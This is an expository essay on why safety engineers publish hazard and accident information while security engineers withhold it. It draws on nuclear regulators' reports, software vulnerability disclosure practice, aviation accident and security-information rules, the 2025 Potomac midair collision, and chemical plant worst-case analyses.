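# Openness in Safety Engineering and Secrecy in Security Engineering

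## Why safety engineers publish and security engineers withhold

Safety engineering protects people, property and the environment from accidents, faults and errors in technical systems, while security engineering protects them from harm that someone causes on purpose. Engineers in both fields study how systems fail. Safety engineers publish hazards, accident findings and design reasoning so that others can avoid the same failure, but security engineers restrict much of the same information because an attacker can use it. These practices conflict when a system can fail both by accident and by attack, as aircraft, nuclear plants, cars, pacemakers and AI systems can.

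English distinguishes "safety" from "security", where many languages have one word for both. In *The Coupling of Safety and Security* (2020), Bieder and Pettersen Gould found two main ways of drawing this distinction in the academic literature. The first is by intent, and the second is by whether a system harms its surroundings (safety) or is harmed by them (security). Intent matters more for questions of publication, because only someone with a purpose can read a document and change plans. In a chapter of the same volume, Blokland and Reniers represent each party's objectives as an arrow. When two arrows diverge by more than 90 degrees, progress for one party means loss for the other, and the parties have a security problem.

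### A valve and an attacker

A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm, such as pressure building up in a closed tank. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can use, and an exploit is a working method or program that uses it.

Suppose a relief valve, which lets pressure out of a tank, fails to open once in 10,000 demands, and its maker prints this figure in a data sheet. Printing it does not change the failure rate, because springs stick and seals corrode as before. But an engineer who reads the figure may fit a second valve beside the first in the buyer's plant. If the two fail independently, both will fail only once in 100 million demands.

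Now suppose that a computer controls the valve and that a flaw in its program lets an outsider hold the valve shut. An attacker who does not know about the flaw might succeed in one attempt out of a hundred, while one who has read a full description might succeed in one out of two. These numbers are invented, but a description does make an attack more likely to succeed. The second valve also provides less protection than calculated, because the calculation assumed that both valves would fail together only by chance, and an attacker can hold both shut at once.

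This difference shows in the methods of nuclear engineers. In *The Interface Between Safety and Security at Nuclear Power Plants* (INSAG-24, 2010), the International Nuclear Safety Group (INSAG), which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), wrote that safety analysts often add probabilities to expert judgement and operating experience. Security analysts seldom do, according to INSAG, because probabilistic techniques are hard to apply to malicious acts. Governments instead describe the attackers that a plant must be able to resist, in a document called the design basis threat. *A Systems View of Nuclear Security and Nuclear Safety* (2023), written for the IAEA by INSAG and the Advisory Group on Nuclear Security (AdSec), lists information among the characteristics of those attackers, along with weapons, explosives and helpers inside the plant. A publication can therefore increase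 the threat that a plant must withstand, but it does not change the earthquakes and pipe breaks considered in the safety analysis.

Publication also helps defenders, because owners who learn of the flaw in the valve's program can repair it. After a repair, the attacker's chance of success falls below one in a hundred. Whether publication helps or hurts depends largely on who acts first, and formal models of disclosure compare the benefit to defenders with the benefit to attackers.

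### How each profession came to its habit

The valve example also shows why safety engineers share. If a plant uses its valve 50 times a year, the valve will fail, on average, once in 200 years, so the plant's operator could work a whole career without learning anything about the fault. Across a thousand such plants, there will be about five failures a year, enough to reveal a bad batch of springs. The same holds for near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. INSAG argued for openness in 2010 on the grounds that when operators exchange experience, an accident at one plant need not happen again at another.

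Bieder and Pettersen Gould describe safety methods that engineers built on previous incidents, and established ways for firms and regulators to work together. Accidents also led engineers to look beyond equipment. After the 1986 Chernobyl accident, the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG) introduced the term "safety culture" for the attitudes that make an organisation give safety problems the attention they deserve.

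Security came to civilian industry differently from safety. According to Bieder and Pettersen Gould, until the end of the Cold War it mainly meant defending the state against other states, and private firms had to think about it mainly where they contributed to military defence. The attacks of 11 September 2001 changed that. The people plants then hired to protect them often came from the army or the police, as INSAG observed, and brought the rule that information should be shared only with those who need to know it.

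Security engineers withhold information for sound reasons as well as by custom. A thief or saboteur looks for a way around whatever protection he finds, so security engineers assume that opponents will read what they publish. In the 2010 IAEA report, INSAG treated denying attackers information as part of the first line of defence, alongside criminal penalties and intelligence work. It was also concerned that news of one malicious act may encourage others to imitate it.

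### The case for openness within security

Some of the strongest arguments against secrecy come from security specialists. The oldest concerns ciphers. In *La Cryptographie militaire* (1883), the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a military field cipher. The second, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not depend on secrecy and that the enemy must be able to capture it without causing trouble.

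A cipher has a method, which all its users share, and a key, a short secret that they can change. An army has to teach the method to many clerks and print it in books or build it into machines, so the enemy will eventually get a copy. Replacing the method then requires new machines and new training, while replacing a key may take minutes. A sensible designer therefore assumes that the enemy knows the method and makes all the protection depend on the key. Later cryptographers added that publishing a design lets outsiders find mistakes that its makers missed. Engineers use the term "security through obscurity" for the opposite practice of relying on attackers' ignorance of a design as a main defence.

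Kerckhoffs's principle requires a design to remain secure if it is published. People sometimes read it more broadly, but it does not require owners to publish designs that fail this test. A nuclear operator cannot move a plant's pumps as easily as a clerk changes a key. When a weakness will take years to remove, the original design was flawed by Kerckhoffs's standard, but the principle gives little guidance on what to publish in the meantime.

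In the early 1990s, people who found a software vulnerability commonly told the maker, or a coordinating body such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, and then waited for a fix, sometimes for a very long time. The full-disclosure movement, which gathered around the Bugtraq mailing list from 1993, proposed publishing each vulnerability to everyone without waiting for a fix. Its supporters argued that attackers might already know of the flaw, in which case secrecy kept only the users uninformed. Users who knew of it could switch off the affected program or shield it. Publication also gave the maker a reason to pay for a repair it might otherwise put off, because its customers knew about the flaw.

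Critics object that a detailed notice helps the many attackers who did not already know about the flaw, while most users will not act on it before the maker supplies a fix. Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, attacked the practice in 2001 as "information anarchy". Both sides had a point, and which is right depends in each case on how many attackers had found the flaw on their own, how fast users could protect themselves, and whether the maker would have acted without pressure.

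Most of the software industry settled on a compromise called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder reports the flaw privately to the maker, directly or through a coordinator. The maker confirms it, looks for other affected products and prepares a fix. They agree on a date for the maker to release the fix with a notice, after which the finder may publish the details. If the maker does nothing, the finder publishes anyway once a deadline has passed. The time between the private report and publication is the disclosure window, and Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws in widely used software, made 90 days its standard. The deadline puts pressure on the maker, as full disclosure did, while the private period denies attackers a head start. How soon a fix can be installed depends on the product. A browser can be updated overnight, but a controller in a chemical plant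 may have to wait for the next shutdown.

### What safety engineers keep private

Safety engineers also keep some information secret. United States law forbids the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents, from releasing cockpit voice recordings, although the board publishes the parts of the transcript that bear on the accident. Confidential reporting schemes publish the lessons from errors that pilots or nurses report, but withhold their names.

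These secrecy rules protect the supply of information that later publications depend on, rather than guarding against an attacker. Pilots who expected their cockpit recordings to be broadcast after an accident would talk less freely, and a nurse who expected to be fired for a mistake would keep it to herself. The rules are also narrow. They withhold a voice or a name, but the cause of the accident remains public.

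### How the nuclear authorities state the conflict

Nuclear regulators have written about the conflict more directly than most, because every large plant has both a safety analysis and a guard force. In the 2010 IAEA report, INSAG said that, as a general rule, people in security should share information only with a small, select group, since it may reveal protective measures or weaknesses, whereas people in safety should pursue transparency. INSAG allowed exceptions to both rules. A plant may need to release some generalised security information so that the public is adequately informed. It may also need to withhold safety information such as a probabilistic safety analysis, which estimates how likely various chains of failures are. A terrorist could use the analysis to find a chain that leads to serious damage and cause it deliberately.

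The 2023 IAEA report keeps the rule but is more critical of secrecy. AdSec and INSAG accepted that a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use, may help someone with malicious intent. They saw no such danger in general material, such as the principles of physical protection, and thought that publishing it might even deter attackers. They also wrote that people in nuclear security share too little, which makes security less effective because fewer people understand the threat and how plants meet it. The two expert panels offered no measurements to support this judgement. But it is consistent with the valve example, since attacks on nuclear plants are also too rare for one operator to learn much from its own.

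The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA) reached a similar position. In 2017 it set up a task force of safety and security experts, who searched national and international rules and reports of past events for places where the two fields affect each other. WENRA's *Interfaces between Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Security* (2019) lists thirteen, including "Communication, Transparency and Confidentiality". WENRA said that security staff need to keep confidential the number of guards, the time they take to respond and the attack scenarios they prepare for. But it insisted that licensees and regulators must exchange security experience as well as safety experience, to prevent similar incidents. It advised them to release information "in a measured way" and to have a process for identifying and protecting what is sensitive.

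In *Two sides of the same coin*, Glesner, Geysmans and Turcanu (2022) studied how the conflict between safety and security looks to people who work with it at a Belgian nuclear research centre. They traced much of the friction there to three paradoxes, meaning demands that contradict each other yet persist together: transparency versus confidentiality, trust versus distrust, and enabling versus restricting movement.

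*Safety and Security in and Through Practice* (Glesner, 2022), the doctoral thesis that includes the study, describes the method. The researchers collected the data through fieldwork between October 2018 and June 2019. They held about twenty interviews, most with staff of the centre and three with employees of the national regulator, each lasting 50 to 105 minutes. They also ran a workshop in which eight employees played safety or security managers, and observed three security training courses and several meetings. They then coded the material in three rounds, moving from labels close to the speakers' words to broader themes.

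A member of the nuclear safety unit said that security staff share information only when they need to, while safety staff share it unless there is no need. An employee on a training course complained that he had instructions for handling certain materials properly but could not send them to colleagues who would have found them useful, so secrecy itself had created a small hazard. An official of the regulator recalled two inspectors in a hospital that used radiological materials. The safety inspector wanted a warning sign, but the security inspector feared that it would show a thief where to look. After discussing it, they put the sign where fewer members of the public would see it.

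The study covers one organisation, and the hospital story reached the researchers second-hand. Some of the friction may also be temporary. A manager at the regulator said the safety side of the work dated from the 1960s and the security side from 2011, and partly attributed the problems of collaboration to that gap in maturity. Many participants described the security unit as less willing to negotiate. Glesner and colleagues proposed regular "tension venues", meetings where both sides would discuss such conflicts openly, but they did not test the idea. Confidentiality also affected the research. Glesner could not see some of the centre's inner workings, and he submitted the final manuscript to key stakeholders for comment. Bieder and Pettersen Gould had noted that the whole field faces this difficulty, because security research may require confidential results, while safety research aims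 to be as open as possible.

### Good reasons for secrecy and convenient ones

INSAG, AdSec and WENRA all rely on professional judgement to decide which information is sensitive. They give examples of sensitive material but no test for identifying it, so an organisation can cite security when it is protecting something else.

In the clearest case, people keep quiet to protect themselves from liability, and their silence does nothing to stop terrorists. In another part of his thesis, Glesner examined Belgian emergency services, where prosecutors gained a larger role after the terrorist attacks of the 2010s. In August 2021, a month after catastrophic floods, judicial investigators searched the National Crisis Centre and the royal meteorological institute to find out who was responsible for failings in the response. Emergency workers had already told Glesner that colleagues hesitated to depart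 from the written plan for fear of a lawsuit, and a member of the Liège fire services reported talk of bringing lawyers to the crisis centre. Glesner concluded that such fears impair open communication and the debriefings from which services learn.

Reputation can similarly motivate secrecy, since a company may fear bad publicity about a flaw more than an attack that exploits it. Trade secrets are a more respectable interest, and the law protects them, but they safeguard a firm's income from its rivals. A maker may be entitled to keep its source code private on that ground, but it should say so rather than claim to be protecting the public.

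A firm's motives for secrecy are hard to judge from outside, because it can be embarrassed by a flaw and also be right that an attacker would use it. It is therefore more useful to examine the passage the firm wants to withhold than to guess at its sincerity. A firm with a good reason for secrecy can say who could do harm with the information and what that person would gain beyond what is already public. The reason usually applies to only part of the document, because people can learn that a flaw exists and how serious it is without learning how to use it. The reason also weakens with time, and largely disappears once owners have repaired the flaw. If a company still wants silence after that, or wants to conceal that an accident happened at all, it is probably trying to keep the information from someone other than an attacker.

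## Air accident reports and transport security secrets

In civil aviation, the law requires both openness about accidents and secrecy about security. An international treaty obliges states to investigate accidents and publish their findings. United States regulations bar airlines, airports and officials from publishing much of what they know about guarding against attack.

### The duty to publish

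Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, a 1944 treaty, contains the standards for air accident investigations. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states, maintains the annex. An investigation's sole objective under the annex is to prevent accidents and incidents. Investigators do not apportion blame or liability, though courts can still do so in separate proceedings.

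Annex 13 also sets deadlines, which IFATCA (the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations) and six other aviation bodies summarised in their *Joint Position Paper* on the publication of final reports. The investigating state must send a preliminary report within 30 days of the accident, or sooner if it discovers something that directly affects safety. It must publish the final report as soon as possible, and within 12 months if it can. Otherwise it must publish an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident, describing its progress and any safety issues that have come up.

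The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) publishes its conclusions and much of its evidence. It places the factual reports of an investigation in a public docket. OpenJurist's *49 USC 1114* also requires it to give a copy of any record it holds to anyone who identifies the record and pays a reasonable cost.

Most of the statute's exceptions to disclosure leave the safety lesson public. The board may reveal a trade secret to protect health and safety after giving the owner notice and a chance to comment, and it need not wait for comments if the delay would be harmful. The board may not release cockpit recordings, but it must publish the relevant parts of the transcript at its public hearing or, if it holds none, when most of the other factual reports enter the docket. When another country is investigating an accident, the board withholds its records until that country issues a final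 report or two years have passed. The board may still use the withheld recordings and records in its safety recommendations.

The board must also withhold safety information that people volunteer outside an accident investigation if it finds that disclosure would discourage them from volunteering more. The Aviation Safety Reporting System likewise keeps reports confidential to encourage pilots to submit them.

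The board also need not release anything that another federal law protects, and one such law covers the measures airlines and airports take against attackers.

### Information that is secret from the start

Congress laid the basis for secrecy about transport security in the Air Transportation Security Act of 1974, after a wave of hijackings. According to the Congressional Research Service's June 2004 study *Sensitive Security Information and Transportation Security*, Congress created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) two months after the 11 September 2001 attacks and authorised it to prohibit disclosure of certain security information. TSA took over the aviation regulator's existing rules in February 2002. The rules now also cover ports and ships, and an amendment that took effect in 2020 extended several categories to railways and other surface transport.

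The regulation itself, which the agency reprints in TSA's *49 CFR 1520*, calls the protected material Sensitive Security Information (SSI). It applies to information that someone obtains or develops in the course of security activities, including research. TSA must have determined that disclosure would do at least one of the following:

- invade someone's privacy without justification;
- reveal trade secrets or confidential business information;
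- be detrimental to the security of transportation.

TSA's public guidance, *Sensitive Security Information*, justifies secrecy mainly by the danger that disclosure poses to transport security. It describes sensitive security information (SSI) as information that adversaries could use to bypass or defeat security measures. Security engineers give a similar reason for secrecy in other fields. The SSI label also covers information withheld to protect privacy and trade secrets, which are separate interests.

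The regulation lists sixteen categories of sensitive security information (SSI). They include airport and airline security programmes, vulnerability assessments, screening procedures, screeners' test scores, training materials and details of where air marshals are working. The last category covers any other information that TSA or the Secretary of Transportation determines to be SSI.

A document in one of these categories is SSI as soon as someone writes it. The Congressional Research Service described such information as "born" protected, unlike classified national security information. To classify a document, an official has to decide that it meets one of the criteria in an executive order, choose among three levels of secrecy and set a date for its release. SSI has a single level and needs no decision about each document. The Service also found no time limit on the protection, but the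 current regulation contains a narrow one. When TSA inspectors find a violation at an airport, TSA withholds the airport's name for 12 months and then releases it, but never discloses the gate or other exact location.

Only people with a "need to know" may see SSI. They include baggage screeners who need the information for their work, trainees, supervisors, and lawyers advising the airline on security rules. Government employees qualify if they need the information for their official duties, so an accident investigator could read an airline's security programme but could not publish it. Private recipients must lock SSI away and destroy it once they no longer need it for security work, whereas any engineer can consult an accident report years later. Anyone who breaks these rules may face a civil penalty.

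An airport or airline that receives an outside request for a document containing SSI must send the document to TSA, whose SSI office reviews it and removes the protected passages before release. When someone requests one of TSA's own records under freedom of information law, the regulation permits the agency to withhold the SSI and release the rest. TSA may also show the full text to the congressional committees that oversee the agency.

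The NTSB can publish a recommendation even when the evidence behind it must stay private. But if the details of a security inspection could reveal a vulnerability, TSA's regulation makes both the details and the inspectors' recommendations secret. Publishing advice to repair a particular door, for example, would reveal which door is weak. But this secrecy also means that other airports learn of the weakness only if TSA tells them.

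### Over-marking and the air marshal

By 2003, pilots, flight attendants and consumer advocates were complaining that TSA applied the label too freely and that this stifled debate about its security measures. The Congressional Research Service reported disputes over passenger screening, employee accountability and secrecy agreements with airports. TSA answered that it had to protect the information to protect the transport system. The options the Service presented to Congress included leaving the rules unchanged, making the standards more specific, setting time limits and creating an oversight board.

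The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2005 that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had no guidance beyond the regulation itself on what counted as sensitive security information (SSI) or who could apply the label. In 2009 Congress amended the statute to prohibit using the label to conceal a violation of law, an inefficiency or an administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment. In 2014 staff of the House oversight committee concluded that TSA had labelled some information as SSI to avoid releasing it, and had released other information against the advice of its own SSI office.

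The best-known test of the rules concerned an air marshal, Robert MacLean. In July 2003 TSA briefed its marshals on a possible hijacking plot. A few days later it sent them a text message cancelling overnight missions from Las Vegas. When MacLean asked why, a supervisor told him the agency wanted to save money on hotels. He thought the decision dangerous and unlawful, and told a reporter. After the story appeared, members of Congress criticised the cancellation, and TSA reversed it within a day. In 2006, after learning that MacLean was the source, TSA dismissed him for disclosing SSI.

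The government had a serious argument for keeping the message secret, because a hijacker who knew which flights had no marshals could choose one of them. But TSA could remove this vulnerability with another text message, and publication led it to do so. The case supports the full-disclosure movement's argument that publicity can force a repair, although few physical weaknesses can be fixed so quickly.

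A federal whistleblower statute protects employees who reveal a substantial and specific danger to public safety, unless the disclosure is "specifically prohibited by law". In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court held by seven votes to two that "law" here meant a statute, not a regulation. The SSI statute only authorised TSA to write rules, so it did not itself prohibit MacLean's disclosure. Chief Justice Roberts acknowledged the government's fear that other employees would reveal more dangerous secrets, but wrote that Congress or the President would have to address it. The decision left the SSI rules binding on airlines and airports, and did not settle whether MacLean had judged the danger correctly.

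### When a crash may have been an attack

Investigators at a crash site often cannot tell at first whether the crash was an accident or a crime. Annex 13 requires the investigator in charge to notify the aviation security authorities as soon as he suspects unlawful interference with the aircraft. In the United States, the NTSB must give up its priority in the investigation to the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) if the Attorney General, after consulting the NTSB's chairman, determines that the circumstances reasonably point to an intentional criminal act. The NTSB may continue its own inquiry, but the FBI controls evidence that prosecutors may need.

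After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the FBI led the investigation and the NTSB gave it technical help. The NTSB issued no accident report on the four crashes and opened no public docket. The public got a detailed account in 2004 from an independent commission that Congress had created. In such cases, the public's knowledge depends on a political decision to hold a separate inquiry.

A missing accident report is a poor sign of a security secret, because states fail to publish so many reports. IFATCA and the other signatories of a joint paper gave two counts. IATA, the airlines' association, recorded 268 accidents between 2018 and 2023, of which 128, or 48%, had no final report by 30 June 2024. The Flight Safety Foundation counted 448 accidents and serious incidents between 2018 and 2022 that involved aircraft over 5,700 kilograms and required a report under Annex 13. Investigators had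 completed reports on only 160 of them, or 36%.

The two figures are not directly comparable, because the foundation included serious incidents. IATA's count also includes accidents from the second half of 2023, for which the 12-month target had not yet passed. The missing reports may still appear. But by mid-2024 any accident from 2022 or earlier was at least 18 months old, so recent cases alone cannot account for the foundation's figure. The signatories added that many interim statements contain little beyond the preliminary report and that some states issue them instead of finishing the work. They called for better training and resources for investigators, which would address a lack of capacity rather than deliberate concealment. Their paper does not show how many reports states withheld for security reasons.

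### The helicopter that did not broadcast its position

The collision near Washington on 29 January 2025 involved secrecy about an aircraft's live position rather than about a report. An Army Black Hawk helicopter and a PSA Airlines jet about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport collided over the Potomac River at about 278 feet above sea level, killing all 67 people aboard.

The NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), is dated 27 January 2026, two days inside Annex 13's 12-month target. In it, the board disclosed the crews' sleep and telephone records, one pilot's recovery from knee surgery, and the Army's rules on when its helicopters should hide their positions.

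Since 2020, aircraft in the busiest American airspace have had to broadcast their satellite-derived position, altitude and speed at least once a second through a system called ADS-B Out. Other aircraft can receive these broadcasts if they carry ADS-B In equipment, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not require. Aircraft also carry transponders, which reply to signals from ground radar and from the collision-warning systems of nearby airliners. A helicopter can therefore appear on a controller's screen without broadcasting ADS-B Out.

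Security policy did not require the crew to broadcast ADS-B Out. FAA rules allow government aircraft to leave it off on sensitive missions. The helicopter's brigade told crews on such flights to use older transponder modes instead, and it counted training flights to mission sites as sensitive. The accident flight was the pilot's annual evaluation with night vision goggles, but its routes and landing sites qualified it for the exemption.

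The crew probably tried to broadcast anyway. About eight minutes before the collision, the transponder switched to Mode S, in which it should also have sent ADS-B. The NTSB thought the crew had likely made the switch so that the helicopter would be visible near the airport. If so, they broke a brigade rule against changing transponder modes in flight. The brigade's commander gave the board a safety reason for the rule, which was the time a pilot would spend looking down at the controls. The operator's manual and a former Army instructor indicated that the change took two button presses.

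An equipment fault kept the helicopter from broadcasting ADS-B data. When investigators examined the transponder in detail, they found its ADS-B function switched off and its time source wrongly set. The board's executive summary describes the transponder's setting as on, but it also attributes the failure to improper settings at installation. The helicopter had produced no ADS-B data since the Army installed the transponder in April 2023. Seven other Black Hawks in the battalion, with the same model of transponder, had stopped broadcasting during 2023 because of a wrong time source, and correcting it restored the signal. The Army's check after installation missed the fault on the accident helicopter, and the Army had no recurring inspection that might have caught it later. The secrecy policy may have helped hide the problem, because pilots who often fly without broadcasting have few chances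 to notice that the equipment does not work.

The board nevertheless concluded that the missing broadcast did not contribute to the accident. The controller could already see the helicopter on radar, and ADS-B would not have appreciably changed the timing of the conflict alert. The jet had no equipment to receive a broadcast. Its collision-warning system detected the helicopter's transponder and announced "Traffic, traffic" 19 seconds before the collision, but did not indicate its location. The system gave no instruction to climb or descend because its designers had set it to suppress such instructions below 900 feet during a descent, to prevent false alarms.

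A receiver in the jet could have made more difference. In an NTSB simulation, an ADS-B In display for the airline crew gave spoken warnings 59 and 35 seconds before the collision, both with the helicopter's direction and distance. The display did not need the helicopter's own broadcast, because ground stations can send out the radar positions of aircraft that transmit no ADS-B. But no certified ADS-B In product was available for that model of jet at the time. The helicopter's crew had tablets that could have displayed a warning 48 seconds before the collision, but pilots seldom looked at them on low flights, and their helmets could not play the tablets' sound.

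Secrecy also gave the flight little protection in its last minutes. Once the transponder was in Mode S, public databases showed the helicopter's track, calculated from the slightly different times at which several receivers picked up the transponder's signal.

The software industry's compromise of warning privately first and publishing later does not work for an aircraft's live position, because other pilots need it within seconds. The military therefore has to decide before or during a flight whether the risk of being followed outweighs the risk of a collision. The NTSB wanted the military to broadcast more often. It recommended that the Department of War (called the Department of Defense until September 2025) let crews turn on ADS-B Out in flight and use it as much as possible in crowded airspace. It also called for at least yearly checks that military transponders work, and for ADS-B In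 with audible alerts on all military aircraft in the national airspace. For civil aircraft, it recommended that the FAA require ADS-B In wherever it already requires ADS-B Out. The security exemption would remain under these measures, but the military would use it less.

The board had argued for ADS-B In since 2008. In 2012 Congress ordered the FAA to begin writing a requirement for some airspace, but it repealed the order in 2018, before the agency had issued any rule. In 2023 the FAA told the board that its existing requirements were sufficient. Acting on the board's published advice would have helped the jet's crew more than ending the helicopter's secrecy.

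Much of the danger was also visible in ordinary safety data. The NTSB's statement of probable cause began with the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path, and its failure to review the route and act on warnings. FAA data from January 2018 to February 2025 showed 348 encounters in which an airliner or other fixed-wing aircraft came within 500 feet of a helicopter on that route or the one that joined it. The board found that the FAA, aircraft operators and other organisations had contributed to the accident by failing to share and analyse data effectively.

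The routes had been public since 1986, but only on a helicopter chart. Investigators interviewed four PSA pilots. Two did not know the routes existed, and the only one who knew them in detail had flown in the area for the military. The board recommended that the FAA print the routes on the approach and departure charts that airline pilots use.

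## Nuclear and chemical plants: public safety documents with parts removed

Owners of nuclear and chemical plants have to explain to regulators what could go wrong and why the plant is still safe enough. If the regulator publishes the explanation, neighbours and independent engineers can check it, but an attacker can use it to choose a target. Regulators usually compromise by redacting sensitive passages before publishing the document. This works only if an outsider can still recognise a bad argument in what remains.

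### The parts of a safety case

A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement about the plant, for example that it will lose all electric power less than once in 20,000 years. Evidence includes test results, drawings and maintenance records, and the argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Engineers divide a large claim into smaller ones until they have evidence for each. Manufacturers build product certification dossiers in much the same way.

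Suppose a reactor needs electricity for cooling and loses its outside supply once in ten years. It has two diesel generators, each of which fails to start once in 50 attempts. If the generators fail independently, both will fail once in 2,500 attempts, and the plant will lose all power once in 25,000 years. But suppose the generators are in the same basement, and one in 20 of each generator's failures has a cause, such as a flood, that disables both. Then the claim of once in 25,000 years is false, because the plant will lose all power about once in 7,000 years.

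An outside engineer needs a floor plan showing where the generators are to find this mistake. The same plan would help an attacker who wants to disable both. He could also misuse the probabilistic safety analysis, as INSAG warned, by ignoring the probabilities and looking for the smallest combination of failures he could cause. Worst-case calculations would help him compare targets, and from the response times he would know how long he had before responders arrived.

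Security planners use the same material. The IAEA's *Regulatory Oversight of the Interfaces between Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Security* (2024) says that sabotage targets include safety equipment identified through the safety analysis. The IAEA's draft guide *Information Security for Nuclear Security* (2024) points out that an operator may regard the configuration of a safety control system as routine, while an attacker may see a weakness in it. The guide also treats a flaw in a minor system as sensitive if it indicates the same flaw in an important one. An editor who reads one passage at a time could easily miss the connection between the two flaws.

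Some public bodies have a legal duty to release safety reports that may contain such details. The IAEA's *The Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Security Interface* summarises a 2018 meeting where participants from 64 countries discussed this problem. They found it especially awkward in the international transport of radioactive material, where one country's regulator may share information fully and another's may restrict it to those who need to know.

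### Nuclear documents after 2001

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civil reactors, took its entire website offline in October 2001, a month after the September 11 attacks. It restored the site in stages, without many of the technical documents. In October 2004 it closed its online document library while staff searched for files that might help a terrorist, and again put the documents back gradually.

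A 1980 law already protected "safeguards information", such as the plans of a plant's guard force. From 2005 the NRC also used a broader category, "sensitive unclassified non-safeguards information", which covers security-related details of plants as well as trade secrets, personal data and the agency's internal deliberations. As with Sensitive Security Information in transport, readers cannot tell from the label alone which interest the secrecy serves.

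Such rules can hide an accident. In March 2006, about 35 litres of highly enriched uranium solution leaked at a plant in Erwin, Tennessee, that makes fuel for the US Navy. No one was hurt, but the solution could have started an uncontrolled chain reaction if enough of it had collected in one place. The NRC had been withholding documents about the plant since 2004, so the public learned of the leak only in 2007, from the commission's annual report to Congress. The commission then released many of the documents. Knowing about the leak would have helped an attacker little, but other operators could have used the information to check their own pipes.

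Applicants for new reactors give the NRC a full version of their safety documents and a public one. The public version of Westinghouse's design document for the AP1000 reactor explains how water flows by gravity from tanks into the reactor after an accident. It also analyzes pipe breaks and other failures, and estimates that accidents that begin inside the plant during normal operation would damage the core about once in four million years. But Westinghouse replaced the floor plans with a notice that they are security-related. Readers can follow most of the argument and question its assumptions, but they cannot use a plan to check which pieces of equipment share a room.

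Britain adds a public review. Under Generic Design Assessment, which began in 2007, a company publishes its safety submission online without commercially confidential or security-sensitive passages, and answers comments from the public. Government inspectors read the full version and publish their own assessments. In 2009 they objected that the control and safety systems of the EPR, a French reactor design, were so closely connected that one fault might affect both. The British, French and Finnish regulators jointly and publicly explained the problem that November, without releasing the circuit diagrams, and the makers changed the design.

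### Worst-case scenarios in a reading room

US disclosure rules for chemical plants followed the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, India, which killed more than 3,000 people. In 1986 Congress required plants to report their stocks of hazardous chemicals to state and local emergency planners. In 1990 it ordered the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to make the most dangerous plants prepare risk management plans, which were to be public.

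Each plan includes an off-site consequence analysis, in which the company assumes a severe release and calculates how far away a toxic cloud, fire or blast could cause serious short-term harm. The company draws a circle with this radius around the plant, estimates how many people live inside it, and lists features such as schools and parks. The analysis doesn't estimate how likely the release is. EPA chose to rely partly on publicity to make companies reduce the danger, rather than prescribe new precautions for each plant.

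EPA originally planned to put the plans online. The Federal Bureau of Investigation and other agencies objected that anyone in the world could then search anonymously for targets. EPA agreed to leave out the consequence analyses, but freedom of information law could still have forced it to release them electronically. In August 1999 Congress suspended the public's right to obtain them this way for at least a year and ordered a study of the risks and benefits of disclosure. The EPA and Department of Justice's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2000) set out a compromise based on supervised reading rooms.

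The Code of Federal Regulations' *Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information* (2000) sets the viewing limits, which were still in force in August 2026:

- The government must provide at least 50 reading rooms across the country. A 2025 notice in the Federal Register put the number at 55.
- Visitors may read the paper copies but may not remove or mechanically copy them. They may take notes, according to EPA.
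- A visitor who shows official photo identification and signs a certification may read the analyses of up to ten plants anywhere in the country in a calendar month.
- A visitor who proves where he lives or works may also read those of all plants in that local planning district, and of plants outside it whose danger zones reach into it.

A person who can read only ten analyses a month would need 125 years to cover all 15,000 plants that were in the programme in 2000. The limit hardly affects someone worried about a nearby plant, but it prevents anyone from quickly compiling a national list of targets.

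People can also use an official online tool, or ask by telephone or post, to find out whether an address might lie in a danger zone. Local planning committees may show people the analyses for their area without checking their identity or counting how many plants they look up. Officials may describe the results in their own words, but they face criminal penalties if they distribute the original analyses or national rankings without authorization.

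The online version of a risk management plan contains ten items from the consequence analysis, including the assumed wind speed, the duration of the worst-case release, the statistical model and the safety equipment the company took into account. Readers can therefore judge whether the assumed wind speed is reasonable, but they cannot see how far the cloud would spread or how many people live in its path.

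### Accidents that happened and attacks that might

The plants' accident record gives nearby residents reason to want to see the plans for themselves. EPA's *Assessment of the Incentives Created by Public Disclosure* (2000) reports about 1,900 serious accidents at the plants between mid-1994 and mid-1999. They caused 33 deaths and 8,300 injuries, and forced 221,000 people to evacuate or take shelter. Almost 80% of the accidents happened at plants already subject to a federal safety standard.

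EPA also had evidence that publicity changes what companies do. Since the late 1980s the government had published the amounts of toxic chemicals that factories release in ordinary operation. Reported releases fell by 43% from 1988 to the time of the assessment, while industrial production grew by 28%. Beierle, writing for the research institute Resources for the Future, reported a 46% fall in the programme's first 11 years.

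Critics attributed the decline mainly to economic incentives, technical changes and other regulations. EPA replied that plants newspapers had named as the worst polluters cut their releases more than others in the same industry. This evidence is suggestive, though unusually high emissions may fall without any press attention. EPA partly answered this objection by reporting that plants with low emissions and bad publicity also made larger cuts than plants without bad publicity. But the comparison covered routine pollution, which is easier to measure than the danger of a rare explosion.

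The security side relied on a parallel assessment by the Department of Justice (2000), which called the risk that terrorists would try to cause a chemical release "real and credible". The department warned that the analyses would offer "one-stop shopping" for targets and that people could use them anonymously over the Internet. It pointed to chemical releases caused during the fighting in Bosnia and to two plots that American police had stopped, but acknowledged that no one had yet successfully carried out such an attack in the United States.

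The two American cases are weak evidence for withholding the analyses, since the plotters already knew the plants from personal experience. But a future attacker could be an outsider, and an attack could do much more damage than a typical accident. EPA and the Department of Justice added that publication would help an attacker at once, while public pressure would take time to make plants safer.

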